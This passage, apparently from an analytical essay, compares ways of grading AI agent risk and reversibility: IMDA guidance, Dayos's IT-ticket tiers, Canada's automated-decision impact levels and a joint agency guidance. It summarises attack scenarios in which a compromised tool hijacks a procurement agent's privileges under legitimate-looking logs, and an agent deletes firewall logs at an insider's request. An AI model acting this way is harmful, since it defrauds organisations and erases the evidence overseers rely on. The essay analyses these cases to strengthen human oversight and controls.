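For a single action, IMDA's choice makes more sense. A $6,200 payment to a fraudster is the same loss whether or not a person approved it. Over a series of actions, though, autonomy can also make the loss larger. Suppose an agent uses the wrong exchange rate and overpays ten invoices a day by $100 each. The error costs $1,000 if a clerk checks the payments every evening, but $20,000 if nobody checks them for 20 working days.

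An assessor can reasonably count autonomy in both an AIVSS score and a likelihood rating based on IMDA's factors, as long as the reasons for counting it differ. But multiplying the two could count the same autonomy twice, because autonomy already raises the AIVSS score.

### IT tickets at Dayos

Another option is to assess the consequences first and then decide how much autonomy to allow. One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, did this for its own IT support. Dayos replaced its ServiceNow ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

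Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

1. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
2. Can the action be undone?
3. Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms |
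| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

The third question is a useful addition because an approval step only helps if someone can realistically carry it out. But Dayos doesn't explain how it combines the three scores, so it's unclear which tier a severe but reversible ticket type belongs in, or a minor but permanent one.

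The percentages measure workload, not risk. One bad production deployment could do more damage than a thousand wrong answers to status inquiries. Tier 2 also carries some risk before an engineer is involved, because the agent reads logs and queries connected systems to make its diagnosis, and EchoLeak showed that reading can be enough to leak data.

### Taking access back

According to the case study, the company can correct errors in Tier 1 "without any lasting damage" because every action in that tier is reversible. That is plausible for most status inquiries, but not for access requests. Suppose the agent gives a contractor access to a folder of salary records on Monday, and the company withdraws it on Friday. This restores the original permission, but the contractor may already have copied the salaries. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the permission change might be R1, while the disclosure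 it allows can be R4.

Password resets could do more harm. If the agent grants one to an impostor, the impostor can read and send email as the employee. Having the user confirm the solution doesn't help, because the impostor is the user in that conversation. The important safeguard is an identity check, which Dayos doesn't describe.

Dayos also has a reviewer audit a cross-section of Tier 1 actions "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, a mistaken grant could last two weeks before anyone looks at it. The reviewer may never look at it, because the audit covers only some of the actions. If the reviewer samples one action in ten, each mistake has a 90% chance of being missed. With five independent mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

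The boundary between the tiers is also unclear, because granting access is a permission modification, which belongs in Tier 3. Dayos may intend Tier 1 to cover routine access requests and Tier 3 to cover administrator rights. A clearer rule would depend on what the user would gain access to. For example, the agent could grant access to a drawing program by itself, but the owner of the salary folder would decide who can read it. Making new access expire after a day or two would also limit how long a mistake lasts.

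### Canada's four levels

Canada grades decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of officials. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies to decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An agent that accidentally deleted a department's database would probably fall outside the directive, because a deletion is not a decision about a client.

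Canada's algorithmic impact assessments can cover systems that don't make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one machine-learning model describe a tool that helps Employment Insurance officers work through a backlog of recalculations by putting cases with a significant impact first. A claimant whose case the model ranks too low may eventually receive the right amount, but could be evicted while waiting, and the late payment wouldn't reverse the eviction.

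The impact level comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its current page, dated May 2026, defines four levels, which are little to no, moderate, high and very high impact. The level also depends on the duration and reversibility of the decision, the context, and the risk associated with the data.

Reversibility used to be more prominent. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page named reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The 2023 directive described effects ranging from "reversible and brief" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. A November 2024 draft, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this scale in slightly different words but listed it alongside context and data. The government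 amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The table below uses the current score ranges and the draft's descriptions of effects. The duties in the last two columns appear in both the 2023 directive and the draft.

| Level | Share of points | Effects (2024 draft) | Expert reviewers | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none, easily reversible, brief | None | The system may make it |
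| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | At least one | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | At least one | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | At least two | A person must make it |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the same numbers of reviewers. In both the 2023 directive and the draft, a Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. As at Dayos, the assessment determines how much a system may do by itself.

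The draft also included measures that would help people get a wrong decision reversed. From Level II upwards, a department would have to give its reasons to anyone it refused a benefit or service. At every level, it would have to offer ways to challenge a decision that are "timely, effective, and easy to access". Without them, a wrong decision may stay in place permanently even though it is reversible in principle.

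### From 65 questions to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points across six areas: project (22), system (17), algorithm (15), decision (8), impact (52) and data (55). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score drops by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

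A system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. The 15% deduction requires at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction. With 62 points, the risk score drops to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. That puts the system in Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision.

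The questions about reversibility and duration are in the impact area, which accounts for about 31% of the points. A system with the maximum impact score and no points in the other areas would be only Level II. That combination is unrealistic, but it means that irreversibility alone can't put a system in Level III. Low scores in other areas can offset it, much as easy factors could offset a nearly impossible one in the Gemini study. A minimum level for certain harms would prevent this. For example, any system that could irreversibly harm someone's health could be rated at least Level III.

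The European Union's AI Act (2024) has something closer to such a minimum. Article 7(2) lists what the European Commission must consider before adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. One criterion is how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. The criterion is meant for the Commission, not for companies assessing their own agents, although an assessor could borrow the rule.

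### Departments that score themselves

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questionnaire, and it has an incentive to reach a low level because that means fewer duties. As checks on this, the department must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publish the final results, and be ready to provide evidence for its answers.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat undermines these checks by telling departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can make a system look less risky than it is. If the department with 90 risk points didn't know the answers that account for six of them, its score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the system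 would be in Level II without any mitigation. Waghmare and Sufi's software, by contrast, assigns its most severe class to any tool it doesn't recognise.

Peer review can catch such errors, but it isn't required at Level I, so a department that wrongly scores a system at that level doesn't need to have the mistake reviewed. At higher levels, the 2024 draft would have reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system.

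Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, warns of problems with attempts to quantify AI risk. In a version of the article on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site, Kaye explains that officials set the points for each question by judging how much it matters relative to the others. The total therefore depends on expert judgement, as an AIVSS score does.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The department would have to explain why a wrong decision is reversible, instead of just selecting an answer. But if the department judged its own safety case, the conflict of interest would remain.

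### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their joint guidance in May 2026. The group has six agencies because the United States has two, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

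In their first scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. The audit logs look legitimate because each action appears under the trusted agent's identity.

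This hypothetical scenario shows how a risk label on a single tool can mislead. The compromised tool was low-risk by itself but became dangerous because of what the connected agent could do. An assessor should therefore rate a tool by the most harmful path that runs through it.

The misleading logs also make recovery harder. They delay discovery, which reduces the chance of recalling a payment. The organisation may have to check every approval because the logs don't separate genuine approvals from the attacker's. It can restore an altered contract from an old copy, but if a vendor has already delivered goods under the altered terms, the organisation may face the kind of obligation IMDA describes.

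### Rolling back the agent or its actions

The agencies advise developers to build in "versioning and rollback mechanisms", which return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. They also tell operators to reduce an agent's autonomy and access after failures. Neither measure reverses actions the agent has already taken.

The agencies recommend that people be able to reverse an agent's actions after a task, as one form of human control, but they don't explain how to achieve this. An organisation that follows the guidance still has to find and test a way to reverse each kind of action.

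The agencies' advice on preserving evidence is more specific. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Losing the logs may do no direct harm, but it makes other harm harder to trace and repair. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

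### Who decides when a person must approve

The agencies recommend human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, deletion of critical records, and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that might need approval are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, IMDA's list would require the workshop's bookkeeper to approve every email the agent sends, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests a shorter list.

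IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions. A low rejection rate, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, could mean that reviewers are inattentive or that few actions warranted rejection, so an organisation could also occasionally insert a request that reviewers should refuse.

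The agencies also say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Dayos only partly follows this advice. People assigned each type of ticket to a tier, but the agent classifies each ticket. If it mistakes a permission change for a routine access request, it also skips the engineer's approval. Dayos could prevent this by giving the agent an account that can't make Tier 3 changes. IMDA recommends this kind of control in general, because blocking an agent's access to a tool is more reliable than telling it in a prompt not to use the tool.

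How long an approval lasts also matters. In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy needs permission to edit files and to run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for a given project or command. This seems backwards, since a shell command can do more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates with monitoring. For example, if a developer has approved a command for fetching documentation and a similar command later includes an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

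The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Several agents may catch a random error by one of them, but they will probably miss an error they all make because they read the same forged invoice.

### Only low-risk tasks

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

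One objection to this rule is that it gives up much of what makes agents useful. IMDA's case studies include several uses that it would exclude. Cyber Sierra built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a company's policies and evidence files. At a financial institution in Hong Kong, the agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents read customers' tax and property documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. These projects show that sensitive work by agents can be valuable, though the companies have an interest in describing the projects favourably and the time saved isn't evidence of safety.

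They also suggest an alternative to excluding the whole task, restricting the agent's authority. The Bank of Singapore agents only draft memos, and people make the decisions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, goes further and uses an agent in its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that limits which records the agent can use and how much it can pay in total. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure hardware environment, so the agent works with reference codes and has no bank details to leak. The cap wouldn't catch an error that paid one employee too much and another too little, but it limits the company's total loss.

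IMDA can be as cautious as the six agencies when controls are weak. It advises against deploying OpenClaw unmodified in critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. That advice could change if the product's security controls improved.

The rule is probably best read as a starting point, because the agencies conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. They also give detailed advice on high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. However, they set no test for when to expand. A strict starting point is also easier to justify for their intended readers, who include operators of critical infrastructure, because compensating customers for a blackout doesn't undo the disruption.

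The rule would add little work for the joinery workshop, where the agent could prepare the eight monthly payments and the bookkeeper could release them. A firm with thousands of payments a month might prefer to let the agent pay small bills to accounts it has used before, and have a person check any new or changed bank details. Whether that counts as low-risk depends on the payment limits and on how quickly the firm could notice and recall a wrong payment.
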